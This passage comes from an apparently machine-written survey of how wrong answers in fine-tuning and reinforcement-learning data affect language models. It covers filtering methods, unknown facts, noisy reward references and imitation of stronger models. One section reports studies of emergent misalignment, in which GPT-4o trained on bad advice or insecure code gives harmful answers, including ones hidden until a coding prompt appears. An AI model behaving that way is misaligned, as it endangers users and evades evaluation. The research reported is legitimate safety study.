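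Filtering can also cost more than it saves. By Diddee and Ippolito's estimate, training on all of Alpaca cost $15.60, while choosing examples from it cost $12.66 with AlpaGasus, $33.80 with DEITA and $111.15 with IFD. (Superfiltering removes most of this last expense.)

One of their results does favour the filters. Samples drawn only from the examples that no filter had chosen did worse than everything else in most tests. The filters evidently select useful examples, but an ordinary random sample contains enough of them to compete with the filtered sets.

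### A better result for the filters in 2026

Later comparisons, including the one in *s1*, show better results for careful selection. The broadest recent test is in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools: Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000 examples), WizardLM (70,000) and CoT (100,000). It averaged scores on reasoning, knowledge and code over five training runs.

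| Pool and starting model | Full data | Random | IFD | Superfiltering | Answer divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, LLaMA3-8B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| WizardLM, LLaMA3-8B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| CoT, LLaMA3-8B | 40.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 45.1 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| WizardLM, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 67.6 |
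| CoT, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 62.7 |

Superfiltering beat random selection in all six settings, and IFD did so in five. But SelectIT, which uses a model's uncertainty about its own ratings, lost to random selection in all six, so the choice of filter matters a great deal. Unlike the models in the 2024 studies, both starting models had already been through instruction training. This may be why Qwen2.5 did worse when trained on the full dataset than on a random sample, since older data can make a well-trained model worse and training on less of it does less harm.

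The 2026 paper's proposed method, in the last column, has the model answer each instruction five times with a lot of randomness. It gives higher scores to instructions whose answers differ widely and in several ways, then selects the highest-scoring instructions from each of 1,000 clusters of similar instructions. Its advantage depends on the settings. On Alpaca-GPT4 with LLaMA3, using 500 or 2,000 clusters lowered the trained model's score to about 46, the same as with random selection.

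### What might explain the disagreement

Filters should help most in pools with many errors, and selecting by DEITA's quality score gained more on Liu and colleagues' noisier pool (0.74 points) than on the cleaner one (0.35). But selecting the longest responses, without checking whether they were right, gained 0.72 on the noisier pool. Answer divergence is even harder to explain as a way of removing errors, because its score depends only on the instruction and the model's own answers, not on the response in the dataset. None of these studies counted the wrong answers in a pool before and after filtering, so the effect of removing them is still unknown.

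The size of the pool seems to matter, at least for some methods. Xia and colleagues found that filters which had beaten random selection on pools of up to 300,000 examples did worse than random on pools of a million. Choosing 10,000 examples from a million means taking the top 1%, where any oddity in the score has a large effect. For example, the instructions chosen from OpenHermes using IFD averaged only 42 tokens. Pool size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Diddee and Ippolito saw filters fail on much smaller pools.

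An example's length looks more important than its score. Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples together and trained models on long ones from each group. Llama3-8B scored 56.2 with examples from OpenHermes and 55.5 with examples from WildChat, higher than with any random sample or any of the six filters. Qwen2-7B's scores were within or close to the range for random samples. Weaker models may gain more from long examples.

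Selecting by score can also favour some kinds of task over others. Filtering Alpaca by ChatGPT's accuracy grades removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole dataset, and the resulting model showed no advantage in coding. The top 5% of examples by IFD included many requests for stories and lists, while the bottom 5% were largely requests to edit or classify sentences. When Xia and colleagues used IFD to take the best examples from each cluster of OpenHermes instead of the best overall, Llama3-8B's score rose from 48.7 to 51.1, although Qwen2-7B's fell slightly. DEITA and answer divergence, which have some of the best records against random selection, both include a step to preserve variety. Superfiltering also did well in 2026 without such a step, so it may be a useful safeguard rather than a requirement.

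Bias in the judging model probably inflated some of the early results. Chen and colleagues used one OpenAI model to choose the data and another to judge the outcome, so if both favored detailed answers, that bias would have affected both the selection and the scores. Diddee and Ippolito found that success on AlpacaEval hardly predicted success on IFEval, which checks whether a response meets explicit requirements, and that with larger budgets the two were almost inversely related. But a judge's bias cannot explain the 2026 gains, which were measured on tests with right and wrong answers.

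The better filters probably have a modest advantage over random selection on pools of around 100,000 examples or fewer. The evidence that this advantage comes from removing mistakes is weak.

### Rewriting examples instead of dropping them

Filtering out an example removes its instruction along with its response. Rewriting the response instead keeps the instruction and so preserves the variety of the dataset. "Selective Reflection-Tuning", which shares some authors with the IFD paper, proposes rewriting data in this way and having the model being trained select which rewritten examples to use.

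Alpaca-GPT4 is a more drastic version, in which GPT-4 answered all of Alpaca's instructions afresh. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on both datasets for *Superfiltering*, which makes it possible to compare rewriting with filtering:

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 27.8% | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| Alpaca, top 5% | 2,600 | 33.0% | 45.2% | 40.7% |
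| Alpaca-GPT4 | 52,000 | 71.3% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Alpaca-GPT4, top 5% | 2,600 | 72.1% | 46.8% | 53.9% |

Filtering raised the AlpacaEval score by 5 points, and new answers raised it by 44. Much of the larger gain could come from style, because GPT-4 was the judge and the new answers taught the model to write like GPT-4. Knowledge, as measured by MMLU, barely changed. But the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 11 points, so the new answers probably did more than improve the model's style.

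The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from correcting wrong answers, because GPT-4 replaced the good ones too. Rewriting also requires a stronger model, whose mistakes then enter the data. Some faults are in the instruction rather than the response. A new response can correct the mean of 6.4, but when the article about the animal rescue in Thailand is missing, it can at best ask for the article.

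## The case that wrong answers in training data damage a model

Varying the share of wrong answers in a training set is a more direct test of their effect than filtering. The model may become less accurate, start guessing when it lacks the information to answer, or behave badly on subjects that the training data never mentioned. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

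### Mixing right and wrong answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o in four subjects: coding, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. The errors were either all obvious or all subtle, except in coding, which had only obvious ones. After one pass over the data, a judge model graded each model's answers to about 100 new questions on its subject, on a five-point scale from excellent to dangerous. With obvious errors, the number of answers in the two lowest grades, poor and dangerous, was as follows:

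| Wrong answers in the training data | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Models learn the errors they are shown, but bad answers became common only when at least half of the training data was wrong. For most proportions of wrong data, subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones. When 75% of the data was subtly wrong, 10 of the legal answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 41 when the errors were obvious.

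Ouyang, T and Jin call the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers dramatic in their abstract and insignificant in their results. The grades partly support both descriptions. With 10% obvious errors in the training data, the number of excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 in finance, from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law, but nearly all the other answers were still good. In coding, the number fell only from 24 to 20.

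The errors may not have caused this drop. The study compares its results with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, and it has no model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers. If the errors were the cause, more of them should have lowered the grades further, but when 25% of the training answers were wrong, the model gave about the same number of excellent answers, 14 in finance and 44 in health. Fine-tuning on answers plainer than GPT-4o's own could have lowered the grades by itself.

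### Harmful answers outside the training subject

Ouyang, T and Jin also asked the models questions unrelated to their training. One finance model, trained on data that was 90% obvious errors, recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow subject makes a model give harmful answers in others. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect earlier in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code.

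The judge model rated 22.5% of that finance model's answers as evil, and 38.9% when the training errors were subtle. For the legal models, the rates were 29.7% and 46.5%. When 75% of the training answers were wrong, the rates were below 10%, and when 50% or fewer were wrong, they were zero. The coding models scored zero throughout.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when 25% of the health advice it was trained on was subtly wrong. Insecure code had to make up 75% of the data to have such an effect.

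A misalignment score of zero may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of good behaviour. When only 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) was about coding. Mixing in good data can therefore hide the problem until a prompt resembles the bad data.

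### Whether accidental errors have the same effect

All of these errors were deliberate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong advice on request, and their obvious errors included telling someone never to see a doctor. Ouyang, T and Jin relied on correctness labels from OpenAI, so their data may well have come from the same source. By contrast, the errors in a dataset like Alpaca are usually mistakes that the teacher model made without being asked for wrong answers.

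The difference matters because emergent misalignment seems to depend on which characters a model imitates. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made models that fine-tuning had misaligned behave better. The researchers think that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate those who would give such advice. An accidental error, such as giving a mean as 6.4 instead of 6.8, does not suggest such a character.

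Wang and colleagues tested the effect of real human mistakes by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and, separately, on 6,000 functions with security flaws from public code. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these models had also become incoherent. Models trained on good human data had misalignment scores nearly as high. Once the researchers excluded the incoherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every human dataset.

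Other results suggest that emergent misalignment is a poor measure of the harm errors do. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, found that fine-tuning a model on harmless aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned, which is similar to some published rates for malicious data. The effect also seems fragile, since Wang and colleagues nearly removed it with 120 examples of secure code. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes quick recoveries in its own experiments largely to differences in response length. For accidental errors, there is better evidence of a loss of accuracy than of emergent misalignment.

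### Correct answers that the model does not know

Even a correct answer can do harm if it is new to the model. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can add facts, but Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had already measured a harmful effect. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on simple factual questions, such as who founded an organization. To find out whether the model knew a fact, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, using different examples in the prompt, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of a fixed size.

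The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes over the data, when its accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to this point the unknown examples did almost no harm, since removing them from the training set made little difference. The damage came when training continued for 50 passes. A linear formula describes the relationship well:

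Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. In a set that is half known and half unknown, learning the whole unknown half should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 points (8.3 × 0.5). The measured fall was the same size, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end. Accuracy fell much further when every training fact was unknown, dropping from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period on questions that the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

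A false fact will usually count as unknown in this sense too, unless it is a misconception the model has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and avoided invented facts, in case they behaved differently from real ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used invented facts and found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. It did not drop when the training set contained only known facts.

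The invented facts helped to explain why. Kaplan and colleagues assigned made-up places to real countries, for example putting "Bergadena" in Greece, and checked whether the model still knew where real cities are. With a million made-up places, accuracy fell by 39 points. When the places had random codes for names, it fell by 4 points at most, although the model learned these facts just as completely. In the researchers' account, each place has an internal representation k, and learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer y for an old place by roughly

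η · a(y) · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, a(y) depends on the answers involved, and the last term measures how much the two representations overlap. "Bergadena" overlaps with Milan, so learning that the first is in Greece also pushes the model towards putting the second there. A random code overlaps with hardly anything.

This kind of forgetting also occurs when models are trained on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on facts it had known fell by 7.4 points from its peak. With self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the loss for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, and the model followed instructions at least as well. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies, covering both long answers and instruction data, in which unfamiliar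 facts led to more false statements.

Besides forgetting facts, a model can give confident answers to questions it cannot answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues tested a remedy by replacing the answers in half of a training set, the half unknown to the model, with "I don't know". The new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the original answers.

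*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which models responded to unfamiliar questions as they had been trained to respond to other unfamiliar questions. Examples like Alpaca's summary of the missing article may therefore affect a model's answers on quite different subjects.

### Wrong reference answers in reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives a reward R of 1 to every attempt whose final answer matches a reference answer, and 0 to the others. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then gives attempt i an advantage

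Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where the mean and standard deviation are over all attempts at the problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. If no attempt matches the reference, no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the problem. A wrong reference answer therefore matters only when the model sometimes produces it, whereas SFT trains a model on a wrong answer that it might never have given.

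*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the suggestion, made in several earlier studies, that models can learn this way almost regardless of whether the reference answers are right. Its main target is a result from Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong and got accuracy on MATH-500 within 5% of what clean data gave.

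Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking program had marked a correct answer wrong because it was in a different format. Using GPT-5 models and manual checks, they identified 16.4% of the dataset as correct, removed it, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was now 9.0 points lower than with clean data on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting the final answer in a box.

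The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that there is no safe threshold. The loss at 10% is small, and they ran this experiment on only one model, but they found no range of error rates over which performance held up, as it did for GPT-4o's finance answers.

These wrong references were mistakes that the model had made earlier, so it often made them again and was rewarded for it. Its average reward was 149% higher than with clean data. Training therefore strengthened errors that the model already tended to make, and when allowed several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training. Wrong references that a model seldom produces can also do damage. Using random whole numbers as references lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model.

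Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much less damage in code generation. They flipped all the rewards for a problem at random, up to 20% of the time, and Qwen3 8B's average score stayed within one point of the score with clean rewards. (At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.) The results differ probably because of how the errors repeat. A flip turns each R into 1 − R and so reverses every advantage. If flips happen with probability p, independently each time, the average advantage is

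(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

With p = 0.2 this is 0.6A, which is weaker but still in the right direction. By contrast, a wrong reference answer is wrong every time the model returns to the problem, so the error does not average out.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and gave a similar explanation. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes steadily reduce its accuracy. However, in one study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random.

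The best evidence on accidental errors comes from Zhu and Kang's second experiment, which used BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn ordinary questions into database queries. They found that human annotators had made mistakes in 372 of 600 examples. They corrected these and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected data. Accuracy on a separately corrected test set was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original data. An error rate of 62% is unusually high, so a dataset with fewer errors would presumably cause a smaller loss. Zhu and Kang also tried an algorithm that adjusts the rewards for a known error rate. Even when it used the true rate, the models trained on the original data remained 5.1% to 16.3% behind those trained on the corrected data.

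## The case that many wrong answers are harmless or useful

The s1 model became much better at mathematics although nearly half of its training solutions were wrong. Several groups have since deliberately trained models on wrong solutions, irrelevant reasoning or garbled instructions, often with little harm and sometimes with a benefit. Some of these groups argue that a wrong answer often follows largely sound work, which is lost if a developer discards the whole solution.

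### Wrong solutions from a model against correct ones from people

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, attempt each training problem 64 times. For most problems they kept one attempt with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the wrong attempts, on the correct attempts, or on correct solutions that people had written. The tests were GSM8K, MATH500 and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy that each model reached during training:

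| Test and model | People's correct solutions | Gemma's wrong solutions | Gemma's correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |

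Fine-tuning on the wrong solutions gave better results than fine-tuning on the human ones in every row. It did not help Qwen2.5-1.5B with mathematics, but that model already scored 53% on MATH500 before fine-tuning.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong ones from the larger Gemma model. To test this explanation, the researchers had the larger model reword the human solutions without changing the reasoning. Training on the reworded versions raised Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH500 from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. However, rewording lowered the perplexity of the solutions only from 4.00 to 3.87, so other changes may have helped. In the paper's example, the reworded solution ends with a line,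 missing from the original, that states the final answer in the form the test prompt specifies.

The other explanation is that wrong solutions are often mostly right. The researchers read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with correct answers and found wrong reasoning in four. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The answer is 9. One solution counted the same three choices three times and got 9 by luck. Another divided the problem into the right cases but counted six choices instead of three in two of them, and got 15. A filter that checks only final answers would keep the first solution and discard the second.

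The human solutions were a weak baseline, though. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% on GSM8K and 19% on MATH500 with four worked examples in the prompt. Training on thousands of human solutions to MATH problems, or hundreds for GSM8K, gave exactly the same scores. Reporting each model's best score also makes some results look better. Averaged over the whole training run, Llama's accuracy on MATH500 was 15% with the wrong solutions and 17% with the human ones, although on GSM8K it was still much higher with the wrong solutions.

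Gemma's own correct solutions are a better comparison for measuring the effect of errors, because the same model wrote both sets. Training on the wrong solutions worked about as well as training on the correct ones for GSM8K, but worse for code and much worse for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of these puzzles after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Even 16% was better than the 6% it solved when it was instead given four examples in the prompt. Chandra and colleagues accept that correctness matters when the solutions come from the same source.

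### Whether to keep traces with wrong answers

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, make the stronger claim that wrong traces are worth adding to correct ones. Their method trains a reasoning model to think for less time on easy problems, using shortened versions of its own reasoning traces. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on all 1,000 traces or on only the 421 that led to correct answers. The model trained on all the traces scored 50.0% on AIME25 and 53.3% on HMMT25, both mathematics competitions, while the model trained on only the correct ones scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues think that filtering out wrong answers mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, from which a model can learn how to break a problem down and check its work.

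Each competition has 30 problems, so the scores amount to 15 problems against 13 and 16 against 10. The full set was also more than twice as large, and the researchers did not train on a random 421 traces to separate the effect of size from that of correctness. (Size may not matter much here. In a separate test on a different model, 200 examples gave 50.0% on AIME24 and 1,000 gave 52.5%.)

Trivial changes moved the scores by similar amounts. When Fan and colleagues replaced the labels that mark the parts of a trace with random words, the model solved two more problems on AIME25 and three fewer on HMMT25. In their main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same full method scored 59.4% on AIME25 and 32.7% on HMMT25. The HMMT25 score is slightly below the score for correct traces alone. The model had also solved 22 of the AIME25 problems before this training,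 so both training sets made it worse on that exam. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that wrong traces help.

### Irrelevant reasoning and garbled instructions

A training example can also have a correct answer but worthless reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied such examples with mazes, because a program can check every step. They used A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first, and recorded the squares it considered as a reasoning trace. They then trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and a correct path. For a second model, they kept the correct paths but gave each maze the trace from a different maze.

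The model trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes, and the model trained on shuffled traces solved 83.3%. A model trained only on mazes and paths solved 10.0%. On another type of maze, the model trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct ones, and a second training run gave a similar result. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces can help a model even if they are meaningless.

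With a smaller training set, shuffling only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. The researchers infer that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can perhaps learn to ignore the content of traces when all of them are irrelevant, but it cannot distinguish the reliable ones when only some are. Accidental errors in real datasets are nearly always mixed with correct examples, which limits what the earlier result implies for them.

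The benefit also disappeared in a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes and tested it on mazes from a different generator. The model solved 99.3% of them after training with correct traces, 78.2% with no traces and 76.6% with shuffled traces, so the shuffled traces did little harm but didn't help.

Errors in the instruction seem to matter even less. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, combined about 123,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, Super-NaturalInstructions and Dolly, then garbled 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions and left the responses alone. Depending on the example, they deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, usually changing about a quarter of the instruction. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.4% whether none or all of its training instructions were garbled. Llama-3.1-70B scored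 82.3% with none garbled and 82.0% with all garbled, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.0% and 90.2%.

In a separate test on Alpaca-GPT4, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction but left any accompanying passage intact. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.0% on GSM8K after training on the shuffled instructions, compared with 56.0% after training on the originals. The researchers suggest that noise stops a model from relying too heavily on particular wordings, and that the model can often work out the task from the rest of the example.

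Fine-tuning on clean instructions had raised the three models' GSM8K scores by only one or two points, so these tests could not have shown much loss of that benefit. The result also does not extend to instructions that lack necessary information, such as Alpaca's request for a tweet about an article it doesn't include, where the harm comes from the invented response.

### A counter-example from reading comprehension

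Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, found that training on wrong reasoning traces severely damaged a model. They had a reasoning model answer questions from SQuAD-v2, a dataset of questions about short passages, where some questions have no answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the traces that led to correct answers, those that led to incorrect answers, or both.

The test was BBQ, a set of questions that tempt a model to rely on stereotypes about age, religion or nationality. Some passages contain the answer, while others are ambiguous and the model should reply that it cannot tell. The ranges below cover the three kinds of stereotype:

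| Training traces | Correct on ambiguous passages | Correct on clear passages |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 12–16% | 67–78% |
| Correct only | 70–87% | 88–94% |
| Correct and incorrect | 54–65% | 73–82% |
| Incorrect only | 11–16% | 15–16% |

After training on incorrect traces, the model could not answer even most of the clear questions. Adding incorrect traces to the correct ones lowered the scores by 9 to 23 points, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues found. A difference in set size is unlikely to explain this, because Kabra and colleagues got about the same scores with a fifth of the correct traces as with all of them.

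The collapse may have come from how the incorrect traces were selected. If the reasoning model often answered questions that had no answer and declined to answer others that did, training only on its failures would teach the new model to make both mistakes. That would explain the new model's low scores on both kinds of passage.

### What separates harmful errors from harmless ones

Another study supplies a useful contrast with Chandra and colleagues' results, because it also used GSM8K. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, wrote a program that inserts a mistake into a correct solution and carries it through to the end. For example, it changes 6 × 2 = 12 to 6 × 2 = 10.41722, so that the solution ends with 15.626 students in a class. They used six types of mistake, all based on errors they had seen a model make, and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B,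 a small open model. Its average score fell steadily from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every solution contained a mistake. (They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.)

The table compares these experiments when all the training examples had the flaw, with scores for unflawed examples of the same kind alongside:

| Flaw in the training data | Model and test | Without the flaw | With the flaw |
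|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled instructions | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning from another maze | Small model, mazes | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| A model's own wrong solutions | Gemma-2-2B, MATH500 | 23% | 19% |
| A model's own wrong solutions | Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 36% | 16% |
| Solutions with invented methods | Gemma-2-2B, MATH500 | 23% | 8% |
| Mistakes inserted by a program | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 13.8% |
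| Misread passages | Llama-3.1-8B, clear BBQ questions on age | 89% | 16% |

The two harmless flaws left the final answer correct. When the answer was wrong, the damage depended partly on how much of the solution was sound. The invented methods come from a further experiment, in which Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for solutions with every step wrong. One solution calculates a ratio of lemons to lemonade by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. The score was 18% when such solutions made up 25% of the training data, 14% at 50%, and 12% at 75%. Some harm therefore appeared well below the share at which bad answers became common in the GPT-4o mixture study.

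Misra and colleagues found that a mistake in the first calculation also did more harm than one in the last. This fits the idea that a model learns from the parts that are still right, since an early mistake makes everything after it wrong.

But a wrong last step is not always the safest kind of error. Misra and colleagues also found that correct reasoning with a wrong final answer did the most harm, and wrong reasoning with a correct final answer did the least. The first kind of example trains the model to write a number that does not follow from its own work, and the test counts only that number. Alpaca's mean of 6.4 has the same fault. In Chandra and colleagues' wrong solutions, by contrast, the answer usually follows from an earlier mistake.

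The difference between facts and procedures matters for a similar reason. A wrong solution to a long problem can still show how to set up an equation, but a wrong date has no correct part to learn from. Much of the evidence of damage from SFT involves facts or advice, while most of the evidence of harmless errors involves worked solutions. Countdown is an exception, since it is purely procedural and wrong solutions still halved the score. A Countdown solution is useful only if the whole sequence of operations is right.

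Errors can do harm even when they resemble the model's own writing. Gemma-2-2B's loss at the start of training was about the same on the invented methods (0.59) as on the correct solutions (0.57), yet the resulting scores were 15 points apart. Similarity seems to help a model learn whatever the text contains, right or wrong. In some cases it makes errors more harmful, as with Kaplan and colleagues' realistic place names and the wrong reference answers that Zhu and Kang took from the model's own mistakes.

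The amount of training may explain much of the conflict between the GSM8K results. Chandra and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 594 wrong solutions in large batches, which works out to between 20 and 30 updates. Misra and colleagues trained on 6,913 solutions in batches of four, for about 6,900 updates at 20 times the learning rate. A few small updates could teach a model the format of a solution, as the style hypothesis predicts, without teaching it the mistakes. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, unknown facts also harmed the model only late in training.

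### Whether later training repairs the damage

Misra and colleagues then gave every damaged model a round of reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding correct answers to the GSM8K training problems. Average accuracy returned to about 60%, regardless of how many of the earlier solutions had contained mistakes. The model first trained on correct solutions scored 60.7%, and the worst of the 360 damaged models finished only 1.8 points lower. A model's score before reinforcement learning did not predict its score afterwards.

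Some fine-tuning was still necessary, because reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.0%. But the content of the fine-tuning data hardly mattered. The model scored 69.3% when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on eight three-line examples containing nonsense such as 655 + 115 = 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and the ability to reason from reinforcement learning. They suggest that long training on full solutions may even be harmful, because it limits the range of approaches the model tries later.

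If this holds for larger models, developers could worry much less about wrong solutions in the data they use before reinforcement learning. So far the evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters and one set of school problems. The repair also relied on correct reference answers, and Zhu and Kang's results show that wrong reference answers cause damage too.

Better answers do not prove that the reasoning has recovered. Misra and colleagues scored only final answers, but Valmeekam and colleagues also checked the steps when they applied GRPO to their maze models. One model trained on correct traces improved its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Its counterpart trained on shuffled traces reached 98.5% accuracy without producing any valid traces.

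This kind of repair also works only on tasks whose answers a program can check, so it could not correct a habit of inventing missing information.

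## What a model inherits from a stronger model's outputs

Habits such as inventing missing information often come from the teacher model that wrote the training data. Every model fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, for example, trains on the mistakes of text-davinci-003. Stanford soon took down its public demo of the Alpaca model because the model hallucinated (stated falsehoods as facts). However, the dataset and training code remained available to download, according to AI Business' *That Was Fast*.

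Volunteers then began to correct the data. SourcePulse's summary of their project, *AlpacaDataCleaned*, lists hallucinations, merged instructions, empty outputs and incorrect answers among the faults they fixed. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the original and corrected versions and found that wrong answers were a minority of the flaws. Other examples asked for something a text-only model cannot do or left out necessary information. When the teacher model answered those requests anyway, its students were trained on made-up answers.

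A student model might not gain its teacher's abilities even from a perfectly corrected dataset. In 2023, many developers hoped that cheap copies of ChatGPT, trained on its outputs, would soon match it.

### The False Promise study

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this hope on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They fine-tuned the models on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. The data included about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a published research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

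At first the copies looked very good. About 70 crowdworkers compared their responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best copy's responses as equal or better. But these ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added more imitation data, and scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving stayed flat or fell. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%:

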